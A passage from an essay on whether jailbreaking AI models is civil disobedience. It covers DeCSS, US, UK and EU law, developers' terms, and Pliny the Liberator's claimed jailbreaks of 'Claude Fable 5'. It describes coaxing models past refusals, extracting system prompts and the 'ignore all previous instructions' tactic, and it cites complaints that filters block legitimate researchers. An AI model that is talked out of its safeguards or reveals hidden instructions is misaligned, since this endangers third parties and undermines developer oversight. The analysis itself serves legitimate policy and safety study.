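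A footnote in the ruling is more relevant to jailbreaks than the DVD dispute is. In it, the Second Circuit observed that simple programs could already turn English descriptions into code, and predicted that computers would increasingly carry out instructions written for people. A jailbreak is often ordinary prose that a model acts on immediately. Under the court's reasoning, Congress could probably restrict such a prompt because of its effect on the model, while leaving people free to criticise the safeguards. But the government would then be restricting plain English because a machine responds to it, which is what worried Fletcher.

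The recipe comparison fits some jailbreaks better than it fits DeCSS. If the model only writes instructions, a person still has to read and follow them before anyone gets hurt. If the model can act as an agent and break into a computer itself, the prompt is much closer to a skeleton key.

### Verse, shirts and plain English

Other protesters tried to show that the courts could not separate the tool from the speech. The programmer Seth Schoen rewrote the unscrambling method as a long series of haiku, and others sold T-shirts printed with the code. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected different versions in an online *Gallery of CSS Descramblers*, which became an exhibit at the trial.

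Touretzky testified that a description in English conveys the same ideas as the code, so it made no sense to ban one and allow the other. Kaplan found the demonstration convincing, but it did not help Corley much. Touretzky admitted that his argument showed only that the order was either too broad or too narrow. If the two versions are equivalent, a court could ban the English one as well.

The judges would answer that the versions differ in how easily people can use them. Johansen's program let anyone unscramble a film, which hardly anyone can do with a haiku. This seems right, although the difference is a matter of degree and shrinks when a computer can translate the poem. A protester can therefore often keep the message while publishing a version that is much less useful as a tool. But the poem could be harmless partly because the working program was already widely available online.

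### The six questions

Both groups opposed the rule that they broke or tried to break, so their acts were direct disobedience if they were illegal. Posting DeCSS was illegal. The legality of exporting the shirts is less certain because officials never answered Levien, but Back believed that exporting the code was probably illegal. The law professor Peter Junger later obtained official decisions about similarly short programs, which *RSA in perl illegal to export* (Back, 1998) discusses. The buyers at least thought they were breaking the law, unlike the organisers of FloodNet.

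Most of the protesters acted openly. Levien signed his request and named the shirt's designer and publisher, and Corley defended himself in court. Only Johansen's two collaborators remained anonymous.

The encryption protesters explained their complaint better than Corley did. Anyone who heard why the bar code mattered could see what was wrong with the rule. Corley attacked the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America, with the slogan "Stop the MPAA", and his site had first promoted DeCSS as a way to get free films. He started talking about civil disobedience only after the court order. Still, he had a reasonable objection to the law, because CSS also blocked lawful copying, such as a film professor putting two short scenes on one disc for a lecture. Kaplan called this concern legitimate, but said that Congress had considered it and decided against a general exemption.

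The shirts harmed almost nobody because the same code was freely available abroad. In the terms used for jailbreaks, their capability gain was close to zero. Zimmermann's case is harder to judge, since PGP was a finished product and outsiders can't easily tell how much intelligence the government lost because of it. DeCSS made copying easier than the few rival programs did. Most of the loss fell on the studios Corley was protesting against rather than on bystanders.

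Wearing a shirt involved little risk, so it is weak evidence that the wearer was willing to accept punishment. Corley took a greater risk, and he obeyed the order to remove the program. But he was also trying to make the order useless, which is hard to reconcile with the respect for law that Rawls expected. The court made the defendants pay the studios' costs but not their lawyers' fees, which it declined to award because it regarded the lawsuit as a test case on important issues.

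Karn, Levien and Bernstein all tried official channels and got refusals, silence and years of litigation. There was no evidence that Corley had tried to give the studios the results. The DMCA has an exception for encryption research, and one factor courts consider is whether the researcher promptly informed the copyright owner. But a report to the studios would not have addressed Corley's complaint, which was about the lock itself.

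On balance, the shirts come closer to civil disobedience in Rawls's sense because they mainly served to make an argument, although the protesters suffered very little for them. Corley's links are closer to what Samuel calls policy circumvention, since they gave people the program whether or not anyone agreed with him.

### How far the comparison with jailbreaks goes

A working jailbreak resembles DeCSS in that people can copy and use it without understanding it. Publishers of either may also argue that a ban is pointless because the method is already everywhere. Kaplan rejected this excuse, saying that a person who sets fire to a pasture cannot defend himself by pointing to a wildfire already heading there. His point is fair when a popular site brings the method to new people, but weaker when the method adds nothing to what they can already do, as with the shirts.

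DeCSS and jailbreaks differ greatly in the harm they could do. DeCSS did one thing, and the worst likely result was that studios lost money. A jailbreak might unlock nothing worse than rude jokes, or it might help someone make a biological weapon, and no court can compensate someone who has died. A person who thinks Corley should have won can therefore consistently oppose publishing a dangerous jailbreak. But a jailbreak that unlocks only harmless answers may deserve more tolerance than DeCSS did.

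The studios also couldn't easily change the copy protection on DVDs. More than five million US households owned DVD players by the summer of 2000, and a new protection system might have made those players obsolete. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can update the safeguards for every user at once. Such updates usually shorten the time in which a published jailbreak can do harm, although a fix for one prompt may not stop similar ones.

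Early notice is also more valuable for an AI jailbreak than it was for the DVD flaw, because an AI developer can often do something within days. If Johansen had told the studios about the flaw in September 1999, they could have done little to protect the discs they had already sold. Corley therefore had a better excuse for publishing without warning than most jailbreakers have today. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception. Users can keep running their old copies, so a jailbreak for such a model is about as hard to fix as the lock on a DVD.

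## Whose rule a jailbreak breaks: criminal law, copyright law or terms of service

Corley broke a federal statute when he posted DeCSS, and the people who exported encryption code at least believed they were breaking one. Someone who jailbreaks an AI model from their own account may have broken only a contract with the developer. That alone would not be civil disobedience under Rawls's or Celikates's definition, since both require breaking the law. In the United States, the laws most likely to apply to jailbreaking are the main federal hacking statute and the section of copyright law that Corley violated.

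### Hacking laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who exceed their authorised access. Some courts used to apply the second offence to anyone who used a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal crime, and so could most jailbreaks.

The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but not for this purpose. By six votes to three, the Court held that people exceed authorised access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Van Buren's corrupt purpose made no difference, because the database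 was open to him.

A jailbreaker with a valid account is in much the same position. The developer lets them send prompts, and they send one that the developer dislikes. A prosecutor could reply that a safety classifier closes off part of the system, so the blocked answer is off limits. But unlike a file, the answer doesn't exist until the model composes it in response to the prompt, so it is hard to say which part of the computer the user has entered. The prosecutor would have a better case if the jailbreak made the model reveal stored data, such as another customer's information or the developer's hidden instructions.

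The Court left open whether a contract can put information off limits or whether only technical barriers can. The CFAA also punishes people who intentionally damage a computer, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of a system. An ordinary jailbreak seems unlikely to count, because the model still works as before for everyone else.

A 2022 Justice Department policy makes prosecution even less likely. Under it, violating an access restriction in a website's terms is not enough by itself for a federal charge, and prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. The policy's definition of such research, quoted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), requires the person to access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, to try to avoid any harm, and to use the results mainly to promote security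 or safety.

A researcher who reports a jailbreak to the developer fits this definition fairly well, but a protester does not. Someone who wants to change a company's policy isn't acting solely to test security, and posting a working prompt doesn't seem like a way to avoid harm. It is also unclear whether an unjustified refusal or a biased answer counts as a "security flaw". Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to cover other behaviour that companies prohibit. A protester would therefore have to rely on the part of the policy about terms of service. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue under the CFAA.

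In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it later named Storm-2139 under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It alleged that members used customers' stolen access keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service, got around the safeguards, and resold the access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The stolen keys make the case a poor guide to what would happen to someone who used their own account and sold nothing.

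British law may be stricter. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Authorisation depends on whether the person had consent to access "of the kind in question". A developer's terms could matter more under this test than under *Van Buren*, because they help to show what the developer consented to. Security researchers have complained for years that the Act has no specific defence for them.

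By contrast, a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise illegal access to information systems when the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble says that breaching terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. A court would still have to decide whether a model's safeguards are a "security measure", and national laws vary. Some governments are adding protections for researchers. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on the disclose.io blog, Latvia's defence ministry consulted until 28 August 2026 on a safe harbour in the country's cybersecurity law.

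Even if a jailbreak is lawful, its output can break the law. Sexual images of children are illegal however someone obtained them, and US law forbids distributing instructions for a bomb with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime. A protester who posts such material as proof that a jailbreak works can't defend the post by saying the jailbreak was lawful.

### Why copyright law probably does not apply

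Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the U.S. Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the review that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers bypass the safeguards of generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

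In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because researchers did not seem to need it. Her reasoning is the most detailed official analysis of whether a jailbreak breaks this law.

Under the statute, a measure controls access to a work only if people need "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to get in. A DVD player has to apply a key to unscramble a film, and a website may require a password. Safeguards on an AI model require no such step from someone who is already logged in. The Register noted that "a near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters and produce an answer. She also doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents anything. The prompt may defeat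 the safeguards' purpose, but as far as the evidence showed, the system processes it like any other.

The first of these arguments, that a safeguard isn't a lock if nobody needs a key, is stronger than the second. The statute's definition of circumvention includes the word "avoid", and a jailbreaker who writes a prompt so that a classifier misses it has, in plain English, avoided the classifier. The first argument would be weaker if a developer unlocked a blocked subject only for approved customers who supplied a special credential, because the safeguard would then look much more like a password.

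The Register applied the same approach to account bans and limits on how many prompts a user can send. She agreed with most district courts that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user lacks permission. So a banned user who opens a new account doesn't violate section 1201, though someone who hacks the login system might. She added that she did not approve of the conduct and was only deciding whether the law covered it.

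Her other reason for refusing was that an exemption wouldn't help. Developers run their models on their own servers and can shut out anyone they like, whatever copyright law says. The researchers' evidence supported her. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied protected images, and kept his subscription fees. He finished the project by opening new accounts. Nobody showed that a researcher had abandoned a project because of section 1201. The Register also worried that an exemption could imply that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

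Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which she said "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning good news because it implies that common techniques for testing AI models don't violate section 1201.

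The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Office on these exemptions, agreed about new accounts and prompt limits but not about all jailbreaks. It argued that a jailbreak is circumvention when it extracts a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer trains the model not to reveal. Because the system prompt exists before the user asks for it, the NTIA's example resembles the kind of jailbreak most exposed to the CFAA. Protesters might also target system prompts to show the public what a company secretly tells its model to do.

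The Register's view doesn't bind the courts, and she considered only models that companies host online, not those that people download. Her analysis still matters more to protesters than an exemption would have, because the Office can exempt people who circumvent an access control but not those who distribute tools for doing so, which is what Corley was sued for. An exemption would therefore have been little use to someone who published a jailbreak. But if the prompt doesn't circumvent an access control, publishing it is unlikely to count as distributing a circumvention tool.

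The Register had invited AI researchers to come back if they could show that section 1201 was hampering their work, and the next review is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that petitions closed on 24 August 2026 and that the Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Any new exemptions should take effect in October 2027. The Register already intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so the exemption for good-faith security research looks safe. In 2024, however, she declined the NTIA's suggestion to interpret that exemption as covering research on biased or otherwise untrustworthy AI.

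### What developers' terms forbid

Most jailbreaks do break the developers' own rules. As of 2025, under OpenAI's terms of use, users could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also prohibited circumventing safety filters. Anthropic's narrower usage policy prohibited intentionally bypassing guardrails to make the model produce harmful outputs, unless Anthropic had authorised it beforehand.

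This difference matters to a protester who jailbreaks a model to get a harmless answer and posts it to show that the safeguards block too much. They have clearly broken a rule like OpenAI's. Under a rule like Anthropic's, they could argue that they have not, because they never asked for anything harmful. Showing that the request was harmless then strengthens their protest but weakens the claim that they disobeyed a rule.

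A company can close a jailbreaker's account and, as Longpre and colleagues note, take legal action. They report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without a warning, a reason or a chance to appeal. After Midjourney banned the artist, it added a clause threatening users who try to infringe copyrights with "legal action or a permanent ban". A ban is the more realistic threat for most users. To win substantial damages for breach of contract, a company would normally have to prove that the breach cost it money, which would be difficult if the jailbreak produced only a few rude jokes. Companies also have reason to avoid a trial that would publicise both the jailbreak and the complaint.

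OpenAI came close to the argument in February 2024, when it asked a court to dismiss parts of the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT into reproducing its articles. The Register found this allegation vague and saw no clear link to section 1201. But the allegation shows that a developer may describe a breach of its terms as hacking when the results embarrass it.

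A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who has never opened an account can repost a jailbreak prompt without breaking the developer's terms, even if thousands of people then use it. The terms therefore restrict the person who tests a jailbreak, although most of the danger comes from spreading it.

### Walzer on disobeying a company

Perhaps a strict definition is the wrong test. People have organised famous protests against company rules as well as laws. Rawls is not much help here, because he wrote about democratic government, and nobody elects the people who write an AI company's usage policy.

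The political theorist Michael Walzer addressed this problem in "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority", an essay in his book *Obligations* (1970). His main example is the strike in the winter of 1936–37 in Flint, Michigan, where car workers occupied General Motors plants until the company recognised their union.

Walzer argues that a large corporation is a kind of private government. It makes rules for its workers, decides who has broken them and punishes offenders. It can do this because the state protects its property and will send in the police if workers occupy a factory. But the state doesn't make the corporation give them a say. Citizens of a democracy may therefore spend their working lives under something close to authoritarian rule. Walzer doesn't accept that they agreed to this by taking the job.

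Walzer concludes that such workers may be entitled to rebel against the company while still owing obedience to the state. The Flint strikers broke the law by occupying the plants, and they defied court orders to leave. But they were fighting General Motors and did not want to overthrow the government that protected its property. Walzer argues that a revolt of this kind can stay civil if the rebels keep their aims limited and avoid serious violence.

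Some of this applies to AI developers. They write the rules and change them when they like. When they close an account, they both make the accusation and rule on it. Users cannot vote on the rules and often cannot appeal the decision.

But most users can leave much more easily than a car worker in the Depression could. A striker risked his income, and perhaps his family's home. A person who dislikes one chatbot's restrictions can switch to another, or download a model and run it without the developer's supervision. This argument is weaker if every leading developer blocks the same subject. Even then, being unable to get an answer from any of them restricts a person far less than having a foreman control their working day.

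Some people do depend on a developer. A small business may have built its product around one model. Researchers who study a popular model can't switch to another, because they want to examine the one that millions of people use. Academics told the Copyright Office that the fear of losing an account could by itself deter them from research, since they needed the same account for other work. Walzer's argument is most persuasive for these users, but they usually lack fair treatment and a right of appeal, and they could demand both without publishing a jailbreak.

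A strike is also collective. Occupying a factory, like holding a virtual sit-in, takes many willing participants, and the workers carry much of the risk. The bibliography on civilresistance.info connects Walzer's essays with the labour movement's traditions of honour and solidarity. A jailbreak, by contrast, needs only one publisher, and strangers may bear the consequences.

Even where a developer has this sort of authority, the jailbreaker has usually broken only the company's rule. The Flint strikers also broke the state's law, which is why Walzer had to explain how they could do so and remain loyal citizens. An ordinary jailbreak is more like an employee's breach of company policy, so even when it is principled, it is civil disobedience only by analogy.

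Losing the label "civil disobedience" has an advantage for protesters, because a lawful protest doesn't need the special justification that lawbreaking does. Whether or not the label applies, they still have to answer for breaking an agreement, which is a fairly minor wrong if the terms were take-it-or-leave-it, and for any danger to other people, which may be very serious.

### A customer, a censored user and a bot hunter

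A security analyst in Ohio might jailbreak an AI model that keeps refusing legitimate questions about her own company's network, then post the answer under her own name with a complaint about the policy. She would probably be breaking the developer's terms of service but no law. Her disobedience would be direct, because she objects to the rule she is breaking. It would be indirect if she had no objection to the safeguards and jailbroke the model to protest against the developer's military contracts. Indirect protest of this kind is harder to defend, because the safeguards protect people who have nothing to do with the contracts, and she could protest without bypassing them.

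A user in China who gets a model to discuss a censored subject may be breaking the law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to users as well as providers. They forbid generating content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, among other things. A provider that finds someone using its service illegally must act against the user and report the matter to the authorities. The forbidden categories are vague enough that a user can't be sure whether a factual question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is safe to ask.

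The Chinese user has probably broken the provider's terms as well, but the real target is the state, because the provider didn't choose this restriction freely and couldn't lift it even if the user persuaded it to. If the user objects to censorship, the jailbreak is direct disobedience to a law, unlike the Ohio analyst's protest. Someone in Paris who asks the same Chinese chatbot the same question breaks only the terms.

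A Chinese user who jailbreaks a model to read about a massacre may still not be committing civil disobedience. A private conversation isn't a public act, and a user who is merely curious isn't protesting. Publishing the exchange would make the act public, but the user would risk arrest. Rawls's theory also doesn't apply in an undemocratic state. But the user's act is easier to justify than most jailbreaks in a democracy, because the rule suppresses political speech, citizens can't vote out the people who made it, and a truthful account of a massacre doesn't give anyone a weapon. It would be unreasonable to demand that the user accept punishment to prove their sincerity. This defence covers only political information, so a Chinese user who unlocks instructions for a nerve agent has no better excuse than an American who does the same.

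The third case involves no disobedience. On social media, people sometimes reply to an account they suspect of being a propaganda bot with a harmless request, to see whether it abandons its script. In the best-known example, an account with a Russian flag that had been posting about the war in Ukraine responded with a cupcake recipe. The exchange is known from an unverified screenshot, so it could be a joke or a fake. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate defend the practice in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) as nonviolent de-escalation and a form of civic peace building, but they never call it civil disobedience.

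A person who exposes a social media bot by getting it to abandon its instructions has disobeyed nobody, so the distinction between direct and indirect civil disobedience doesn't apply. The instructions come from the bot's operator, and a stranger has no duty to respect them. The person has probably not agreed to the model developer's terms either, at least for this conversation, and replying to a public post is a normal use of the platform. If anyone has broken a rule, it is more likely the operator. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had caught five covert influence operations using its models, linked to Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel.

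Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking, but the word fits awkwardly, since no developer blocks cupcake recipes.

The defence of the practice is still fairly strong. Propaganda bots work partly by making a few people's opinions look like a crowd's, and exposing one corrects that impression without removing anybody's post. Day and colleagues add that if the account belongs to a person, the question does little harm beyond confusing them. That is true of a single reply, but someone who gets hundreds for holding an unpopular opinion may feel harassed. The test is also becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at resisting such requests. A bot that ignores one may pass for human, which Day and colleagues concede could make propaganda look more authentic.

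## Pliny the Liberator's public jailbreaks of 2026

Real jailbreakers are harder to classify than the hypothetical analyst in Ohio. Pliny the Liberator, who posts under that name on X, is one of the best known. On 10 June 2026, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, he announced that he had "liberated" the model and attacked its restrictions as authoritarian. On 24 July he said he had a universal jailbreak for all the major models but would withhold it for a disclosure period.

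### What he says he wants

OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. By 2:29 p.m., Pliny had posted a prompt that anyone could paste into ChatGPT to get past its restrictions. VentureBeat (2024), which interviewed him by direct message, reported that ChatGPT would then write explicit lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray. Jailbreaks of other models had produced more worrying material, including instructions for making methamphetamine.

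Pliny told the interviewer that he jailbreaks AI models because he believes in transparency and freedom of information, and because he thinks taking the "chains" off them would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. He called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" and said that jailbreaks unlock useful things such as humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis. He also enjoys the contest. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he said, and each new jailbreak feels to him like a personal victory over well-funded researchers. He described disclosing jailbreaks publicly as a public service, because it helps companies find harmful flaws and fix them in time.

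This last reason is hard to reconcile with his view that guardrails are fruitless. If he is right, helping a company repair them isn't much of a service. He also told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He could say that he serves the public by showing that a product is less safe than its developer claims. That would be a good reason to publish evidence that a jailbreak works, but it doesn't explain why thousands of strangers need the prompt.

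By December 2025 he was more dismissive of guardrails. That month he and another jailbreaker, John V, gave their first major podcast interview. The show notes for the episode, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), call guardrails "security theater" that makes models less capable and nobody safer. In support, the notes mention the arguments that restricting the best models achieves little because models anyone can download are close behind, and that the real work of safety happens in the physical world rather than in a model's training.

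The first argument is about capability gain. Neither the guardrail nor the jailbreak matters much if a downloadable model can already do what the restricted one does, but the best downloadable models are still some months behind. That may be enough time for defenders to repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find. The second argument is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and a laboratory, where other safeguards might stop them, but an attack on a computer network may need only code.

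Pliny's experience also suggests that filters have some effect. In 2024 he said that the hardest systems to jailbreak included those with strict content filters that wiped the whole conversation. A filter that slows an expert may stop most other people, as long as the expert doesn't publish his method.

### His dealings with AI companies

Anthropic once offered a $30,000 bounty in a public challenge to jailbreak its safeguards, but Pliny declined to take part. According to Latent Space, he complained about interface bugs, failures in judging the attempts, and changes to the criteria for success. He also wanted the challenge's data made public. BT6, a group of 28 hackers that he and John V lead, likewise isn't interested in projects whose data it cannot release.

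The first three complaints are about whether the contest was fair, and the show notes give only his side. The demand for open data is the most specific thing he has asked a developer to do. When a company buys jailbreaks and keeps them private, it can improve its own defences, but outside researchers learn nothing about weaknesses that other models may share. That objection is reasonable, but a full release would include any attacks that worked. Anthropic could have met part of the demand by publishing the failed attempts at once and the successful ones after a fix, with the dangerous answers removed.

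Turning down the bounty is some evidence that he doesn't do this mainly for money. According to the show notes, he and John V have also refused work from large companies. But he told VentureBeat that he earned his living from contract work, some of it red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). His public jailbreaks presumably also serve as good advertising for that work.

AI companies have treated Pliny fairly gently. In 2024 he said that several had contacted him and been "quite impressed", and that none had banned him, although he had received warnings. According to later reports, OpenAI banned his account and then reinstated it. The reinstatement would fit his claim that companies find his work useful, but OpenAI may have just been correcting a routine enforcement decision. He seems to have had an easier time than the artist whom Midjourney kept banning.

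### The June announcement

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it said that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. That figure is an average across all sessions, so a biologist or a security engineer might still trigger the switch several times a day, while a novelist might never trigger it.

Researchers soon complained about the safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of the biology and cybersecurity filters blocking people were already spreading online, and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. It called them frustrating, but said Anthropic was within its rights and at least consistent. It described the safeguards on frontier language model development as more damaging. Anthropic had described these in the long technical document that accompanied the release. They affect AI researchers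 directly, and they are more likely than a filter on nerve agents to make people suspect a commercial motive, because Anthropic's competitors also develop frontier models.

So Pliny had specific policies to protest when he posted on 10 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He published several screenshots as proof. He also released what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, including its rules on tone, refusals and handing requests to the weaker model.

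Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information from public sources that would not meaningfully help anyone cause harm. According to Anthropic, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness that nearly all language models share, but he had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

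Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". In the usual sense, talking a model out of a refusal can count as one. Anthropic was using a stricter definition, which requires a jailbreak to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny's jailbreak of GPT-4o, which involved lyrics and X-rays, wouldn't meet that definition either. The stricter definition is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but it lets a company say that nobody has jailbroken its model even when users can get it to do things it was trained to refuse.

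The factual part is harder for an outsider to settle. A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text. Since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, some of the screenshots may have shown the weaker model's answers, in which case the classifiers had worked as intended. Anthropic can check its own records, so it is better placed to know than anyone else. But it had a strong interest in defending a product it had just launched, and its review could only find misuse that Anthropic knew how to recognise.

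Not everyone accepted Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's more powerful model and wrote that people had bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks within days. His post is a couple of sentences long and doesn't respond to Anthropic's rebuttal, so it is better evidence of how security experts saw the episode than of what Pliny achieved.

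Matthias Urlichs, one of Schneier's readers, thought that even a real success would not mean much, because the vast majority of users could not repeat it. Pliny seemed to have used every trick he had, along with experience that almost nobody else has. This is a good argument about a jailbreak that its inventor keeps private, but not about one that he turns into a prompt for others to paste, as Pliny did with GPT-4o. In June, the proof that SecurityWeek describes consisted of screenshots and the system prompt, which are much less useful to an attacker than such a prompt.

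Anthropic's account of the danger is more convincing. Someone who wants to show that a company's safeguards have failed has good reason to show his most impressive result, and general information about explosives isn't very impressive. Pliny may have held back something worse, which would be to his credit, but if so, the public had no evidence of it.

If the outputs were harmless, Pliny's protest endangered nobody, but it also didn't show that the safeguards fail where failure would matter. Dangerous outputs would have been better proof, but publishing them would have been much harder to defend.

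### The July reversal

Two days after Pliny's post, the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Amazon had reported, and the model did not return until 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. When Pliny announced his universal jailbreak on 24 July, he said he was withholding it because he feared more model bans.

This large change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind about guardrails. Someone who thinks guardrails are theatre will not expect a published jailbreak to hurt many people, but may still expect the government to react by taking a model away from everyone. For a freedom-of-information campaigner, that would be a terrible trade, because users would lose the whole model in return for one prompt that unblocked part of it.

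Security researchers usually delay publication because attackers could use a flaw before the vendor fixes it, but Pliny said he waited because he was worried about what officials would do to the models. His delay also protects people the jailbreak could harm, but only incidentally. If the government promised never to restrict another model, his stated reason for waiting would disappear, but the jailbreak would be just as dangerous.

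It is also difficult to know what he had. The word "universal" doesn't specify how many dangerous subjects the technique covered, and "all major models" is a further claim about several companies' defences. Nobody else can test the method while he withholds it. The claim is plausible because Pliny has broken one leading model after another, but the argument over the June screenshots shows that his announcements can differ greatly from a developer's findings. It is unclear what came of the disclosure period.

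### A pseudonym, mixed motives and no precise demand

Neither announcement clearly broke a law. Pliny probably breached the developers' terms of service both times. He could argue that Anthropic's policy only forbids bypassing guardrails to get harmful outputs, and Anthropic described the June outputs as harmless. The system prompt carries more legal risk than the screenshots, because it is stored data. His silence about his method in July was not a further breach.

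Pliny doesn't seem to think of himself as a lawbreaker either. In 2024 he said that some concern about legal action was wise, but that he knew of no clear laws on jailbreaking. He is defying companies, whereas the people who bought the encryption T-shirts believed they were defying a statute, which was much of the appeal. His acts are direct disobedience, since he objects to the restrictions he gets around, but they are civil disobedience only by analogy under Rawls's definition or Celikates's.

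Pliny made both announcements publicly but kept his identity hidden. He gave the 2024 interview on condition that he could use his pseudonym, and the podcast disguised his voice. But he has used versions of the same name for years, companies know how to reach him, and the online community he started in 2023 has grown to about 40,000 members. Unlike someone posting from a new account, he therefore has a reputation to lose. That would not help someone injured by one of his prompts, a limitation that matters more for the ready-made GPT-4o prompt than for the June screenshots or the method he withheld in July.

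As a protest, the June post is weakest in its demand. Walzer might partly accept the criticism that Anthropic is "authoritarian", but it doesn't specify what Anthropic should change. The company could narrow its biology filter, drop the restrictions on AI research, publish figures on wrongly blocked requests or let users appeal. Pliny's wider statements suggest that he would rather it removed all its guardrails, including the filter on bioweapons as well as the ones that annoy biologists. Few of the researchers who complained about Fable 5 would go that far.

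His choice of examples made this worse. Getting a model to talk about explosives shows that its refusals are weak, but not that they are unjust. A cancer researcher's blocked question, posted next to the harmless answer, would have made a better case against the policy and might not have required a jailbreak.

Pliny says he jailbreaks models partly for the "kicks" that worried Manion and Goodrum. He also acts as if he were in a race, beating GPT-4o within about four hours of launch and announcing his success against Fable 5 within about a day. But a protester also has a good reason to act on launch day, because reporters are paying attention. Mixed motives don't disqualify him. Rawls says only that self-interest cannot be the whole justification, and plenty of people who joined sit-ins must have enjoyed the company or the excitement. A better test is whether he would give up the win when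 the cause required it. In July he gave up at least the public display of his method, which makes that announcement stronger evidence of principle than the one in June.

Pliny has risked less than most of the earlier protesters. Anthropic answered the June post with a statement to the press, and a closed account is a minor penalty compared with the lawsuit Corley faced. Whether Pliny would accept a serious punishment is unknown. The ban on models that he feared in July would have mainly affected other users.

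### Does withholding make him a researcher?

In June, Pliny went public a day after the launch, which gave Anthropic almost no time to consider a report of the flaw or a complaint about the policy. His bad experience with the earlier challenge explains why he might not trust a private channel, but it doesn't show that a complaint about Fable 5 would have failed. The July case appeared different because "disclosure period" is a term from coordinated disclosure, which a finder can practise whatever he thinks of the company.

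But coordinated disclosure also requires the finder to give the details to the people who can fix the problem, and an announcement on social media doesn't do that. If Pliny sent working details to each of the developers, his July act was a researcher's disclosure plus a public notice. If he told them only that he had found a jailbreak, they had to search for the flaw themselves, and the delay gave users no protection against anyone else who discovered the same method. The announcement may even have made things slightly worse, because it gave other jailbreakers reason to believe that such a method existed.

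A real report would also have put him in an odd political position, because the delay is meant to let developers strengthen safeguards that he wants gone. A critic can consistently help repair a system while arguing for its abolition, and one who does so is easier to trust with dangerous information. But the report and the protest would then be separate acts. Developers could fix the flaw without answering his complaint, and he could keep making it without ever publishing the prompt.

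## The Amazon report and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon reported it privately to Anthropic and then to the US government. By Friday night of launch week, nobody could use the model, and it remained unavailable for almost three weeks. Very few people had read Amazon's report, but the disruption affected every user, even though people generally expect a private report to do less damage than a public one because fewer people learn the method.

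### How the report reached officials

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5. Amazon was one of the programme's first partners. It had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had good reason to want the launch to succeed.

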